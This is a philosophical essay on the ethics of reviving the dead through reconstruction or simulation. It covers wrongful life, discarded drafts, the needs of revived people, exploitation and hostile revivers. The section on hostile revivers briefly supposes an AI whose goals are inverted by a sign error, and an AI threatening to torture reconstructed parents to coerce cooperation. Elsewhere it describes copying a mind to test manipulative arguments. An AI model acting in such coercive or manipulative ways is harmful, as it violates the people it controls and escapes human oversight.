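Boonin argues that people can harm the dead, but he is much more lenient about creating people. He holds that it is not wrong to give someone a life worth living if that person could not have had a better one. David Heyd goes further and thinks nobody can compare a life with never existing, so even a wretched life does not harm the person who has it. Boonin suggests that the slave case misleads us because people with bad lives have usually been made worse off by somebody, and we forget that this child is an exception. The encyclopedia's reply is that philosophers have had this distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think such choices wrong.

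On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it, so an act can be wrong without wronging anyone. The hasty revivers acted wrongly on this view because they could have made a happier woman, but that doesn't give the woman with migraines a complaint of her own.

Other philosophers try to explain how an act can wrong someone without making them worse off. In an example James Woodward uses, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The agent saved Smith's life but still wronged him. Similarly, the slave child might have a right not to be a slave. Parfit doubts that such a right counts for much if the child is glad to be alive, since we might suppose the child waives it. The right also seems to imply that an enslaved couple would wrong their children by having them, since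 all their children would be slaves. An appeal to exploitation avoids both difficulties, because the couple who took the money used their child unfairly and the enslaved couple did not.

Exploitation is a danger when somebody pays for a revival. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a company, OpenMind, that creates a mind called Emma for its own purposes. It does not plan to love her, and it can foresee harms to her that are not mainly for her benefit. The paper concludes that OpenMind plausibly wronged Emma, and that this view does not require objecting to ordinary parenthood. Unlike OpenMind, a grieving mother who orders a new version of her son means to love him, although the person she plans to love is the son who died.

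### Shiffrin's gold bar

Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that creating someone needs a justification even if their life turns out well. Suppose a benefactor drops you a gift of a gold bar from the sky and it hits you on the head. You end up better off, and you may be glad it happened, but the benefactor has still harmed you. She accepts that a rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, because this spares her something worse, but not simply to make her richer. Conceiving a child does not save it from anything, since nobody was in trouble beforehand, and the child will face illness, grief and death without having agreed to them.

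Shiffrin does not say that procreation is always wrong, but Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, thinks she has made a compelling case for anti-natalism, the view that it is almost always wrong to bring people into existence. The usual reply is that most people are glad to be alive and do not regard their birth as an injury. This doesn't quite answer her, because the person with the gold bar may be glad too. A stronger objection is that her idea of harm is hard to define. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save his life puts him in a painful state, but it seems wrong to put that in the same class as cutting someone open for no reason.

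Shiffrin gives several reasons not to assume that a child would consent to life. Nothing terrible happens to the child if the parents do nothing, a life can contain severe harm, nobody can leave it without great hardship, and the parents know nothing about this particular child. Revivers who create a new person face most of these objections, though they would know her mind in far more detail than any parent could.

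If the revivers bring back the original person, they may also be sparing her a great harm. A woman who died in a car crash at thirty lost decades she wanted, and revival could restore some of them. An Epicurean would say that death did her no harm, so revival only gives her a benefit she didn't ask for, like the gold in Shiffrin's example. But by that reasoning, a doctor who restarts a patient's heart doesn't save the patient from harm either. Shiffrin's argument is therefore a serious objection to making a new person with the dead woman's memories, but a weak one to bringing back the woman herself. Revivers who can't tell which they are doing can't fully justify it as a rescue.

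Two other complaints depend on whether the revived woman is the same person who died. Only the original woman can object that the revivers left her dead for two centuries when they could have acted sooner, or that they ignored her refusal, since a new woman with her memories never refused. On most theories, though, either woman has a grievance if she is given a life of misery or servitude.

### Living through it again

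In a resurrection simulation, the reconstructed person gets her memories by living through the events she will remember. A conscious being suffers every toothache and bereavement before the revivers have anyone to bring into their own world.

In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell argues that humans have always suffered, yet very few would prefer not to exist. He adds that the simulated people could have an afterlife full of "tremendous joy", and that a limited amount of suffering might matter little by comparison. He speculates that the contrast could even make the joy greater.

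Perhaps few people would prefer non-existence, but revivers may have gentler methods. A man can be glad to be alive and still be unwilling to live through 1916 again. Whether the good outweighs the harm also depends on the afterlife going well, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

The later joy also has to go to the person who had the pain. It does if the revivers carry someone's mind from a simulated deathbed into the afterlife. Her experience continues, she remembers what she went through, and her existence as a whole may be well worth having, whether or not she is the original person. But if a simulated soldier is not the same person as the soldier who died in 1918, the original soldier gains nothing, and the revivers have made a second man suffer terror.

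Some people in the simulation might suffer without being revived afterwards. Turchin argued for simulating everyone because revivers can't reconstruct a grandmother without her neighbours. If they keep only the grandmother, the neighbours have lived through a famine for her sake. Discarded histories add many more victims. If Homer fails to compose the *Iliad* in one run, the AI may abandon that run, along with everyone who suffered in it. Even checking Anna's memory of a blow against 100 histories would mean putting 100 versions of her town through whatever happened there.

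A commenter on Cannell's post argued that re-running the past adds no suffering, because the pain has already happened and an exact copy makes the world no worse. Only the peaceful afterlife would be new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects this kind of view in *Quantity of experience* (2006). If the view were right, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so no one could add pain to the world, even by torturing someone. Bostrom concludes that two brains in the same state have two experiences. His argument is persuasive. Even if he were wrong, the commenter's view would give revivers little help, because it applies only to exact copies, and the pain is new wherever the AI has to guess what happened.

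Turchin proposes skipping unbearable suffering and filling in its after-effects. He would set the threshold high, at something like dying in flames. Since most people never feel anything so bad, he expects the cuts to leave their identities intact, but most ordinary suffering would also remain.

A lower threshold would reduce accuracy. In Turchin's example, someone has toothache all night and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. There is no record of the decision. The AI can work it out by simulating the night, but if it skips the night, it has to choose at random. One wrong choice hardly matters, but after ten skipped nights, each followed by a choice between two equally likely options, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. Turchin concedes that for an exact copy "you have to go through all the suffering of your life again", and that not everybody would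 accept this even in return for paradise.

He also notes that an AI able to predict people's later states of mind without running them would not need to simulate history. But if functionalists are right, a calculation detailed enough to give the exact effects of agony might itself be agony. Cannell thinks people's lives are so entangled that sparing one person suffering during the simulation could change everyone else, so he would repair traumatised people only after their simulated deaths. For people who never agreed to relive anything, a gentler and less accurate simulation seems preferable. If it would change them too much, that is a reason to look for another method or wait.

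### Minds that come out wrong

There are far more ways to get a mind slightly wrong than exactly right. Turchin illustrates this with a person who consists only of a name, John Smith, which has many near-misses such as Smiht, Misth and Smitt. He expects that generating minds at random would mostly produce garbage or damaged minds, and that the damaged ones would probably suffer. He would therefore start from a general model of the human mind in which almost any settings give a more or less normal person.

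That should prevent the worst failures, but it doesn't guarantee a coherent past. Turchin quotes a critic who expects inconsistent memories, personalities that don't fit their experiences, and skills nobody practised. A woman might play the violin well without remembering any lessons, and remember her husband's funeral as taking place a year before their wedding.

David Archard argues in *Wrongful Life* (2004) that someone who knowingly creates a child unable to enjoy a right thereby violates that right. This would apply to revivers who knowingly produce a mind too damaged to learn or form relationships. Even Boonin's defence does not cover these revivers if the mind's life is worse than no life at all. The violinist is much better off. She needs an explanation and perhaps treatment, but she could have a good life.

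The revivers may still want to delete her and try again. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) explains that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, may be enough to make a being matter for its own sake. On that view, an early version of her matters as soon as it can suffer, even if it runs for only an afternoon. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn that people might modify, copy and destroy digital minds in ways we would call grave rights violations if the victims were human.

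If an attempt to revive Anna produces someone slightly different who wants to live, deleting that person seems clearly to wrong her. Editing her to match the records might also kill her if it replaced enough of her mind, so the revivers should ask her first. Turchin's plan for randomly generated people includes leaving them switched on and treating them well.

If a draft is in agony and can't say what it wants, the revivers can pause it, which stops the pain and leaves a chance of repair. But a draft who can speak may want a permanent end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of giving digital people a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected. Revivers who accepted that right couldn't keep restarting that draft in the hope that a later repair would change her mind.

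### How many failures for one success?

Suppose a successful revival is worth 100 to the person who wakes. Each failed draft suffers a harm of 5 before the revivers notice. They can then delete it or repair it well enough to give it a further life worth 40. The table shows how many failures one success could justify, ignoring the cost of computers and care.

| View | Revivers delete the failures | Revivers repair the failures and care for them |
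|---|---|---|
| Total view | Fewer than 20 | No limit |
| Total well-being, but suffering counts triple | 6 at most | No limit |
| Everyone created must have a life worth living | None | No limit |
| Nobody may be made to suffer for another person's revival | None | None |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on what happens to the drafts afterwards. A repaired draft has a net value of 35, or 25 if suffering counts triple, so on most of these views it is no longer a loss.

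In practice revivers would know only the odds. If one attempt in ten succeeds, deleting the nine failures expected for each success leaves a balance of +55 on the total view, or −35 if suffering counts triple. The total view would allow deletion at any success rate above about 5%, and the stricter weighting at any rate above about 13%.

Deletion can be defended as a gamble taken on each draft's behalf only if the draft that failed could itself have turned out well. On this defence, each draft had a one-in-ten chance of a wonderful life, which gives an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5, or +5.5, and parents also take risks on behalf of their children. But if different guesses would have produced somebody else, pain was the only possible outcome for the draft that failed.

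If every draft is Anna, the revivers can argue that she runs the risk for her own benefit, like a patient who needs several operations. But such a patient lives through the failed operations and then enjoys the result. The Anna who finally wakes in good health has no memory of the deleted drafts, and none of them experiences her happiness.

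## What would revived people need in order to live well in a changed world?

Suppose the revivers avoid all these failures, and Agnes, the weaver who died in 1380, wakes up healthy and in her right mind. Everyone she knew is dead, and nobody needs a weaver. Writers on cryonics have thought about this situation for longer than most, because their readers hope to be in it, but even they have paid more attention to reviving people than to how those people would live afterward. Alcor's mission includes helping its patients rejoin society. In *Revival of Alcor Patients*, Merkle (2018) concedes that the cryonics community has historically ignored this part, then goes on to discuss scanners and repair robots.

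### What a revived person would have lost

For *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (2021), Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra asked 1,478 Americans in July 2020 what worried them about cryonics. The most common answer was waking up without their loved ones (45%), ahead of the low chance of success (32%), not understanding the society they woke up in (29%) and pain or trauma (28%). The respondents were mostly young, and nearly all called themselves tech-savvy, so a strange society would probably trouble other people more than these results suggest.

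Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, gives three answers to what he calls the loneliness argument. Friends and relatives may sign up too. Someone who otherwise expects oblivion will probably prefer a life without friends. A revived person can also make new friends and look up the family's descendants. The first two answers suit people who chose cryonics, but Agnes's husband couldn't sign up, and she never weighed loneliness against oblivion. The third is better, but forming new relationships takes time, and they don't replace the children a mother has lost.

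Children would need guardians as well as friends. Huxtable (2017), in *Cryonics in the Courtroom*, discusses JS, a fourteen-year-old English girl dying of cancer, who asked the High Court to let her mother arrange for her body to be frozen, and the judge agreed. If doctors revived JS in two hundred years, she would still be fourteen and would need someone to bring her up. A very large share of the dead were even younger. A baby from 1380 would have no language or trade to lose, so if someone adopted her, she might adjust better than anyone.

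Adults would also lose their livelihoods. Shaw accepts that revived people would have no money and possibly no useful skills, but adds that such challenges would at least keep them from being bored. Minerva's encyclopedia entry *Cryonics* (2021) raises a more serious possibility. People in the distant future may rely on mental or biological tools, and life among them could be unbearable for someone from the past who lacks them. Agnes could learn to read, but she might never be able to follow a conversation between people who think ten times as fast as she does.

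Revived people and those around them might be shocked by each other's beliefs and ways of living. A man who still despises his Jewish neighbours, as he did in 1850, could find that nobody wants his company.

Shaw expects the press to hound the first few people who come back. Historians would have a better reason to call on Agnes, who could answer questions about village life that can't be settled from documents. The revivers already know more about her than her husband did, because they have the complete design of her mind.

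At some point Agnes will also learn how she was revived. Doctors could tell a cryonics patient that she is thinking with her own repaired brain, but Agnes's revivers would have to tell her that they started from a court roll and some bones, guessed most of the rest, and don't know whether she is the woman who died. This may not trouble her, or it may make her wonder whether her grief for her children is really hers.

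### People who have had to start again

The nearest evidence comes from living people who have moved to an unfamiliar society or returned to a changed one. Refugees can lose their home, work, language and relatives at once. Surveys of refugees in rich countries generally find more depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than in the rest of the population. The estimates vary widely, but in most of them the majority of refugees have neither condition. Much of the trauma comes from war or persecution before they arrived, so these findings apply more to the soldier who died in 1918 than to Agnes. But refugees also tend to do worse when they wait years for legal status, can't find work or are separated from their families, and revivers could do something about those problems.

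People who leave prison after decades return to a country that has changed without them. In their first weeks outside, they are far more likely than other people to die of a drug overdose, which is a reason to provide the most help at the start. But former prisoners have problems that Agnes wouldn't share, such as a criminal record, and many had an addiction before they went in.

Neither prisoners nor refugees are very like the revived dead. A prisoner grows older along with his friends, and may get letters and watch television. A refugee can sometimes phone her mother or hope to go home. Agnes would lose everything in what felt to her like one night. But people who can rebuild a mind may have much better treatments for a distressed one.

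The single case of Hiroo Onoda comes closer in some ways. Onoda, a Japanese officer, held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he didn't believe the Second World War had ended. He came home to crowds of reporters and a country whose new values dismayed him, and within about a year he left to raise cattle in Brazil, where his brother lived. He later married, and in 1984 he moved back to Japan and opened a nature school for children. He ended up with family, useful work and some distance from the press, none of which requires advanced technology.

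*The cryonic refugee* (2022), by Richard Gibson, asks whether a future society should treat revived cryonics patients as refugees who have fled through time. Gibson thinks they will probably need help from the state. But he concludes that they don't meet the 1951 Refugee Convention's definition, because it requires a particular kind of persecution and a particular reason for being unable to return. Any duty to help them must therefore have another source.

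The revivers put Agnes in a changed world without asking her, whereas a country that takes in a refugee usually didn't make her flee. They therefore owe Agnes more than a host country owes a refugee, and a few months of language classes won't be enough to meet that obligation.

### When a revived person can't leave

Robert Ettinger, who launched the cryonics movement in the 1960s, thought his readers had nothing to lose, because anyone who disliked the future could commit suicide or "climb back into the freezer". Moen (2015) argues in *The case for cryonics* that even a small chance of success can make cryonics a rational choice, since the alternative is certain death.

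The philosopher Daniel Story objects that there are worse outcomes than staying dead. In *Cryonics*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, Story (2022) defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can no longer end it. In one of his examples, a patient wakes with severe dementia and machines keep them alive for centuries. In another, a person can't adjust to a radically unfamiliar society that forbids suicide and can prevent it. In two others, researchers or a technology company keep people alive for their own purposes, but the first two examples don't require anyone to be cruel or greedy.

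Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, argues that nobody can be sure people advanced enough to revive the dead would be too decent to trap them, and that even decent people could trap them. A virtual world might ban suicide for reasons that make sense for nearly all its residents, yet the ban could ruin the life of someone from another century. Story also notes that a person can be deeply miserable and free to commit suicide, but unable to bring herself to do it.

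He admits that he can't say how likely any of this is. His argument shows that revival carries a risk, but not that the risk outweighs the possible benefit. The risk is harder to excuse for people revived from traces, because a cryonics patient chose to take it, whereas Agnes's revivers would be making that choice for her.

### Reviving families together

The obvious way to relieve a revived person's loneliness is to revive the people they miss as well. In a survey by Gillett and colleagues, 29% of respondents said they would be significantly more likely to sign up for cryonics if their loved ones did too. Turchin observes that a person revived alone would be lonely and would want her parents back, and that her parents would then want their own parents back.

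Revivers could follow that chain backwards, one generation at a time. At 25 years to a generation, about 25 generations separate Agnes from people who died around 2000. If the revivers left ten years between generations, she would wait about 250 years. But her grown-up children would be there when she woke. They would speak her kind of English and, having already spent ten years learning how the new world works, could explain it to her better than any official.

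The plan wouldn't work for a daughter who died at three, because she would wake ten years before her mother and grow up with someone else. Revivers would have to wake young children and their parents together. The plan also fails wherever a whole generation left too few traces for revival.

Not everyone wants their relatives back. A woman who outlived three husbands may not want to see all of them again, and a woman whose husband beat her may want him kept away. The revivers should ask people whom they want to see before promising anyone a reunion.

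Anyone deciding whether to revive a person's relatives also has to consider the relatives' own interests. Martin wrote that he had had his life and didn't want another, but his widow may be revived and beg for him to be brought back too. Her loneliness is real, but it doesn't cancel his refusal. Even if a husband left no instruction, his wife's need for company isn't a good enough reason to revive him.

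If revivers rebuild relatives separately, those relatives might disagree about their shared past. A wife rebuilt from cheerful letters may remember a happy marriage, while her husband, rebuilt from an unhappy diary, remembers a miserable one. Living couples also disagree about their past, but they can usually assume that they both lived through it. A resurrection simulation would reduce the problem because the couple would have lived through the same simulated marriage, whether or not it matched the original.

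### Lessons and upgrades

Turchin's plan for the afterlife includes gradually educating people and gradually improving their minds so that they can cope with the new world. Education is easier to defend because Agnes can ask questions, argue with her teachers and skip a lesson, so she will have had some part in working out whatever she comes to believe.

Revived people might still need upgrades if Minerva is right about the tools that later people will depend on. But Agnes may need an upgrade before she can understand what it would do to her. Small steps would help. She could try a better memory for a week and give it back if she doesn't like it. After fifty such steps she might be very different from the woman who woke up, but people also change a great deal over fifty years, and she would have agreed to each step.

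A revived person's agreement to an upgrade means little if refusing would leave her unable to work or make friends. Revivers who offer upgrades should therefore also make sure she has a place to live well without them, among people who think at her speed.

### A heaven built by the revivers

Most people who hope for a life after death have religious hopes and don't imagine waking up in an unfamiliar future. Turchin's simulated afterlife would therefore match those hopes at first and then teach people gradually, which he compares to being in school again.

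Agnes probably expected purgatory first and heaven later. Even if the revivers left out purgatory, she would look for God and for her dead children, and the revivers would have to supply both. Her prayers would go to whoever was running the program. The children would either be unconscious imitations, unable to feel the love she gave them, or conscious beings whom the revivers had created to play a role.

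Agnes's situation differs from two in which kind people sometimes deceive someone for her own good. In the film *Good Bye, Lenin!*, a son hides the fall of the Berlin Wall from his mother after she wakes from a coma, because her doctor has warned that a shock could kill her. Agnes is healthy, and if the shock is too much for her, the revivers can treat it. Some carers of people with dementia stop correcting a widow who thinks her husband is alive, since she would forget the answer and grieve again the next day, but Agnes will remember what she learns.

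Agnes could understand the most important facts on her first day: she died, a very long time has passed, people woke her, this isn't heaven, and those people aren't certain that she is the same Agnes. Turchin might reply that the truth is too complicated for her to take in at first. A full account would be, so they can leave explaining computers for later.

A staged heaven would also do damage once it ended. When Agnes found out the angels were staff, she would have little reason to believe them about anything else, including whether she was free to leave. She might have confessed things to an angel that she would never have told a stranger. And if she had thanked God for her new life, the revivers couldn't count that as approval of what they had done.

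The sensible part of Turchin's idea is that people should wake somewhere familiar. The revivers could give Agnes a plain room with a fire and a companion who talks as her neighbours did, without telling her anything false. She might still conclude that she was in heaven, a reasonable guess for a villager who remembers dying and now feels wonderful. Her companion might let her sleep first, but should correct her soon. If the revivers left her believing this for a year, they would be deceiving her almost as thoroughly as if they had built a heaven for her.

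People alive today can ask in advance to wake in an illusion. If a woman writes in 2026 that she would like to wake in her grandmother's kitchen and learn the rest gradually, the revivers don't wrong her by arranging it. Many people would probably like some say in how they are revived. In the survey, 44% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up for cryonics if they could specify the conditions of their revival, compared with 37% if it were as cheap as cremation.

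### What the revivers would owe

Revivers would owe Agnes a home, medical care, teaching and an income, whether or not she is grateful or talks to historians. They would also owe her regular company from the same people, since a new stranger every morning would make things worse. To protect her privacy, they should let her live under another name and decide who may see the design of her mind. If they have already put her papers in a public archive, as they did with Anna's diary, they should at least offer to close it.

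False memories are one reason to tell Agnes early how she was made. Another is that she might otherwise find out by accident, perhaps from a newspaper. Adopted people who find out by accident often feel that their family has lied to them all their lives, which is partly why adoption workers, who once encouraged secrecy, now generally advise parents to tell children from the start.

She would also need a safe, painless way to die again that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people who woke her. If her mind runs on a computer, someone would also have to delete every stored copy. Even then, another team could rebuild her from her bones and the court roll, and the new woman wouldn't remember having tried this life and rejected it. She could go through the same misery and make the same request any number of times. A right to die again would therefore give her little protection unless her revivers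 recorded her decision where later revivers would find it, and those revivers had to obey it.

The main objection to granting a revived person's request to die at once is that early despair often passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 revived people ask to die in their first month, and 80 of them would be glad to be alive two years later. If the revivers agree at once, those 80 lose lives they would have valued. If everyone has to wait two years, the other 20 suffer for two years and gain nothing. A six-month wait would cut that suffering to six months and, with enough help, might still save most of the 80. Some delay can therefore be justified, but a very long one is hard to defend.

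Story gives another reason for delay. He borrows the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. Having a first child is the usual example. Story thinks waking in the distant future would probably be another, so nobody can confidently judge beforehand whether it would be good for them. Agnes can hardly judge any better in her first month, when she still applies the standards of 1380 to everything. But the change could also make her like the new world less, so the revivers have no right to assume that she will come to like it.

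A waiting period doesn't suit everyone. Martin has already thought about the question for years, so if revivers wake him by mistake, they have no right to make him think about it for another six months. Someone with severe brain damage may be unable to ask for anything, so she would need an independent person to ask for her.

The wait also has to be measured in the time the revived person experiences. In one of Story's examples, a virtual world runs 10,000 times faster than the world outside. A resident who asked to die and got an answer twelve hours later by the outside clock would have waited nearly fourteen years.

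Revivers could offer a pause instead of death. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, a 2017 paper by Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg, defends freezing terminally ill patients before they die. They argue that this ends a patient's suffering, as euthanasia does, but leaves a chance that her life could resume. A pause would help a revived woman who is waiting for a treatment, or for her husband. It might also help Agnes if she thinks suicide is a mortal sin but sees nothing wrong with a long sleep. It wouldn't help someone whose despair would have passed with time, because she couldn't adjust while paused and would wake up feeling the same in an even stranger world.

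People alive today could choose their own waiting period, for example by writing that revivers should refuse any request to die made in the first year after revival. Huxtable asks whether JS, while dying, was entitled to make decisions for the person she might become, whose interests could be different. A one-year limit seems fair because it is meant to protect that later person from a hasty choice. An instruction never to let her die seems less fair, because it was written without knowledge of the new life and would overrule someone who has lived it.

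## How could revived people be exploited or tormented, and what would prevent it?

The revivers who owe Agnes a home, company and a safe way to die again could also withhold all of them. If her mind runs on a computer, they could cut off her sight or leave her alone for what feels like a century. Her revivers could also examine the design of her mind to find out what frightens her, which an ordinary kidnapper would have to guess.

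Copying gives them still more power. Suppose a company wants Anna to sign away the rights to her diary. It could run 1,000 copies of her, try a different argument or threat on each, and delete them all. It could then use the most successful approach on the Anna it means to keep, who would think she had made up her own mind.

A revived person would have few people to turn to. Her family may be dead, and she may still be legally dead herself. Her revivers might then charge her for the revival.

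### What people might want from the revived

Suppose Agnes's revival cost $2 million and she can pay back $50,000 a year. At 3% interest, the debt gains $60,000 in the first year, so she will never clear it. If the revivers can keep her healthy indefinitely, she won't escape it through old age either. American courts have let doctors charge a reasonable fee for treating an unconscious patient who couldn't consent, and the revivers may cite this as a precedent. But a hospital can't force that patient to work off her bill, and she usually has a home and a job to go back to.

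Exploiters may want revived people less for their labour than for something only a particular person can supply, such as a famous voice, a secret or a grandmother's company. In *Survey*, a forum thread collecting the worst plausible outcomes of cryonics, one contributor imagines revived people as a slave caste whose owners have altered their minds to make them obedient. Another doubts that anyone with the technology to revive people would gain by enslaving them. That seems right for work such as weaving, since a society that can revive a weaver can also build a machine that weaves better.

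Descendants might keep a revived grandmother as a dependant without thinking of it as exploitation. If they run her only on Sundays, she experiences one Sunday after another without a break. Her family ages seven years for each year she lives, so a grandson who was ten when she woke will be eighty after she has lived ten years. The family may love her and treat her kindly, but she can't make a friend or finish a book unless they leave her switched on.

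Well-meaning researchers could do more harm. In one story in the thread, scientists experiment on revived minds because the laws protecting human subjects don't cover them. They copy a mind millions of times, run an experiment, reset the copies and start again. The contributor compares this to HeLa cells, a line grown from cells that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, in 1951 without asking her. In another story, people keep revived members of a hated generation in a zoo with two-way mirrors.

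A government might want to revive a dead spy to learn what she knows. If she resisted, interrogators could restore her to her state before the first question and begin again, using whatever she had already revealed. Courts might want to punish the dead for things that were legal when they did them. The thread's example is someone put on trial for having eaten meat, with their own memories as the evidence. If the defendant is a new person with those memories, the court would be punishing them for something they never did.

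### How people already use the dead

In *Artificially alive*, Divon and Pentzold (2025) analysed 50 cases in which people used generative AI to recreate someone who had died, and sorted the cases by purpose. The cases came from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia.

| Mode | What people do with the dead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacularization | Stage famous people for entertainment | Whitney Houston performing on tour |
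| Sociopoliticization | Make victims of violence speak for a political or commemorative purpose | A murdered woman describing how her husband killed her |
| Mundanization | Talk with dead relatives in everyday life | A chatbot of a parent |

Divon and Pentzold use the term "spectral labor" for making the dead involuntary sources of data, likeness and emotion that other people extract, circulate and sell. In *AI Can Make the Dead Talk*, an allAfrica article for a general audience, they say they collected more than 70 cases of people "brought back to life to serve, not to live." These include Queen Elizabeth II as a rapper and a woman raped and murdered in Tanzania whose likeness is used to warn others not to travel alone.

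The work of less famous people can also be used after they die. The University of Helsinki's *Dead labour* asks why the protections that Hollywood performers won after their 2023 strike shouldn't extend to other workers. It mentions Aaron Ansuini, a student at Concordia University in Canada, who in 2021 was enjoying an online course taught through recorded lectures by a professor who had died in 2019.

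A large company could make such uses routine. Meta filed a patent application in 2023 for a system that would simulate a user's social media activity after their death, though the company says it has no plans to build it. Divon told 404 Media, in *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*, that most of the cases in the study were small, separate projects. He warned that if a platform built simulation into its ordinary service, the company could treat users' inaction as agreement.

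The study doesn't estimate how often people use the dead in these ways, and the word "labor" is partly a metaphor, because Houston's likeness can't get tired or want to stop. Any wrong is either to Houston herself, which depends on the disputed arguments about posthumous harm, or to living people such as her family. If revivers made a conscious Houston sing every night, she would literally be doing forced labour, and they would be wronging her whether or not Pitcher's theory is right.

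We also can't infer that people who enjoy the likeness would accept the singer's enslavement. Many presumably enjoy it because they know it isn't conscious. But slave owners knew that the people they owned could suffer, so recognising consciousness wouldn't be enough to protect the revived. The study gives better evidence that people who can profit from the dead, or find comfort in them, often go ahead without their consent.

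### Hostile revivers

Some people fear revival because they might wake in the power of someone who wants them to suffer. A human torturer's victim eventually dies, but a hostile agent who controlled a digital mind could keep it alive for as long as the computer lasted. The agent might also alter the mind to feel more pain than any human brain can. The risk of suffering on this scale is often called an s-risk.

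The malice that could lead someone to torment revived people has precedents. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries about sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, and even more about fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, suggests that an AI could also become a hostile reviver through a mistake as small as a plus sign replaced by a minus in its goals.

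One reason to doubt that revived people would be tormented is that most dangerous AIs would have no interest in making anyone suffer. Turchin expects an AI with a goal unrelated to people, such as making paperclips, to kill them for their atoms without deliberately hurting them. A sadist with enough computing power could invent victims and wouldn't need to revive the dead. But revenge, punishment and blackmail require particular people. For example, an AI might threaten to torture someone's reconstructed parents to make that person cooperate.

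So it is reasonable to take hostile revival seriously while thinking it much less likely than neglect or misuse. The person who started the thread on cryonics compares a rich sadist with a well-meaning scientist who puts a half-conscious patient through a thousand miserable years of attempted repairs. They think the scientist is at least ten times as likely, perhaps a hundred, but that some people would find the sadist more than a hundred times worse.

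### Could good revivers outnumber bad ones?

Turchin replies that benevolent AIs could rescue the victims of hostile ones without reaching them. He reasons that if 100 copies of you woke in boxes that looked identical from inside, and 99 of the boxes were red on the outside and one was green, you should be 99% confident that yours was red. He applies the same reasoning to what a person should expect to experience next.

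1. A hostile AI in some other universe is tormenting Anna.
2. A benevolent AI creates 1,000 minds that remember everything she has felt up to this moment, but whose pain has stopped.
3. Anna now has 1,001 possible next moments, and in 1,000 of them she is safe. Turchin concludes that she should be 99.9% confident of escaping.
4. The hostile AI continues tormenting its own Anna, so the benevolent AI repeats the procedure for her next moment.

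The benevolent AI can't observe the other universe, so it doesn't know whom to rescue. It would have to create such continuations for every possible sufferer and share the work with similar AIs elsewhere that generate minds at random. Turchin thinks this would be the same procedure as resurrecting all the dead. Even one rescue copy at each step would be enough in principle, because the chance of still being in the original torment would fall to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

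The argument needs several large assumptions.

- Every possible universe exists, including those with benevolent AIs.
- A mind that remembers being Anna is Anna's continuation, even if nothing physical connects them.
- Her chance of finding herself in a given place depends on how many of her copies are there.
- Benevolent AIs control far more computing power than hostile ones and can coordinate without communicating.

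Turchin thinks a sufferer who was unsure about the philosophy could still give the scheme a 10 to 50% chance of working. Someone who gave each of these four assumptions an independent 50% chance of being true would put it at about 6%.

He observes that if a copy isn't the original, a hostile AI can't bring Anna back to torment her, so the fear and the remedy seem to depend on the same view of identity. But Anna could have good reason for the fear and still get no help from the remedy, because someone might believe that a reconstruction is Anna only if its makers worked from information she left behind. On that view, a hostile reviver who had her diary could bring her back, but a matching mind generated at random in another universe would be somebody else. And even if no copy is ever the original, the hostile AI is still tormenting a conscious woman.

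A deeper problem is that the fourth step leaves somebody in torment. If a government tortures a prisoner and I create a thousand free men who remember his cell, the prisoner is still being tortured. Just as many people are in pain as before, even if, as Turchin would say, the prisoner should expect to become one of the free men. Like Turchin's argument about refusals, this reply should persuade only someone who cares about the proportion of good outcomes and not just the number of bad ones.

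The claim that hostile AIs are rare also has weak support. Turchin argues that if they controlled most observers, we would probably be in torment now, and most of us are not. That is some evidence against a universe where most observers are tormented, but weak evidence about who will control revival in 2400. He concedes that a hostile AI could use all its resources on one randomly chosen victim, and might then outnumber that person's rescuers.

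The rescue could also cause harm. In earlier versions of the plan, the benevolent AI copied people while they were still suffering, which would have multiplied the pain. Turchin accepted reviewers' objections and now starts each copy at the moment of relief. But if the AI rescues every possible sufferer, it will create many minds with memories of torments that nobody went through. Turchin says nobody should force an AI to carry out the plan before the AI is superintelligent, has proved benevolent and can judge for itself whether the plan is good.

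### Should someone alive today leave traces?

Ruth, who is alive in 2026, can keep her letters and recordings or have them destroyed. If she really had nothing to lose, as Ettinger told his readers, keeping them would be what Story calls a no-risk bet. The possibility of a bad revival makes it an ordinary bet. If Ruth counts staying dead as zero, and assumes for the moment that nobody could revive her without her traces, leaving them pays when

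*g* × *V* > *b* × *H*

where *g* is the chance of a good revival, *V* is its value to her, *b* is the chance of a bad revival and *H* is the harm it would do. The table sets *V* at 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of a good revival | Chance of a bad revival | Harm of a bad revival | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 100 | +4 |
| 5% | 1% | 1,000 | −5 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 1,000 | +4.9 |
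| 5% | 0.01% | 100,000 | −5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0 |

Ruth can decide whether to leave traces without knowing how likely revival is overall. If a good revival is 50 times as likely as a bad one, she should leave them unless the bad one would be more than 50 times as bad as the good one would be good. Very rare outcomes can still matter. If the sadist is a hundred times less likely than the obsessive scientist but a hundred times worse, both reduce the expected value of leaving traces by the same amount.

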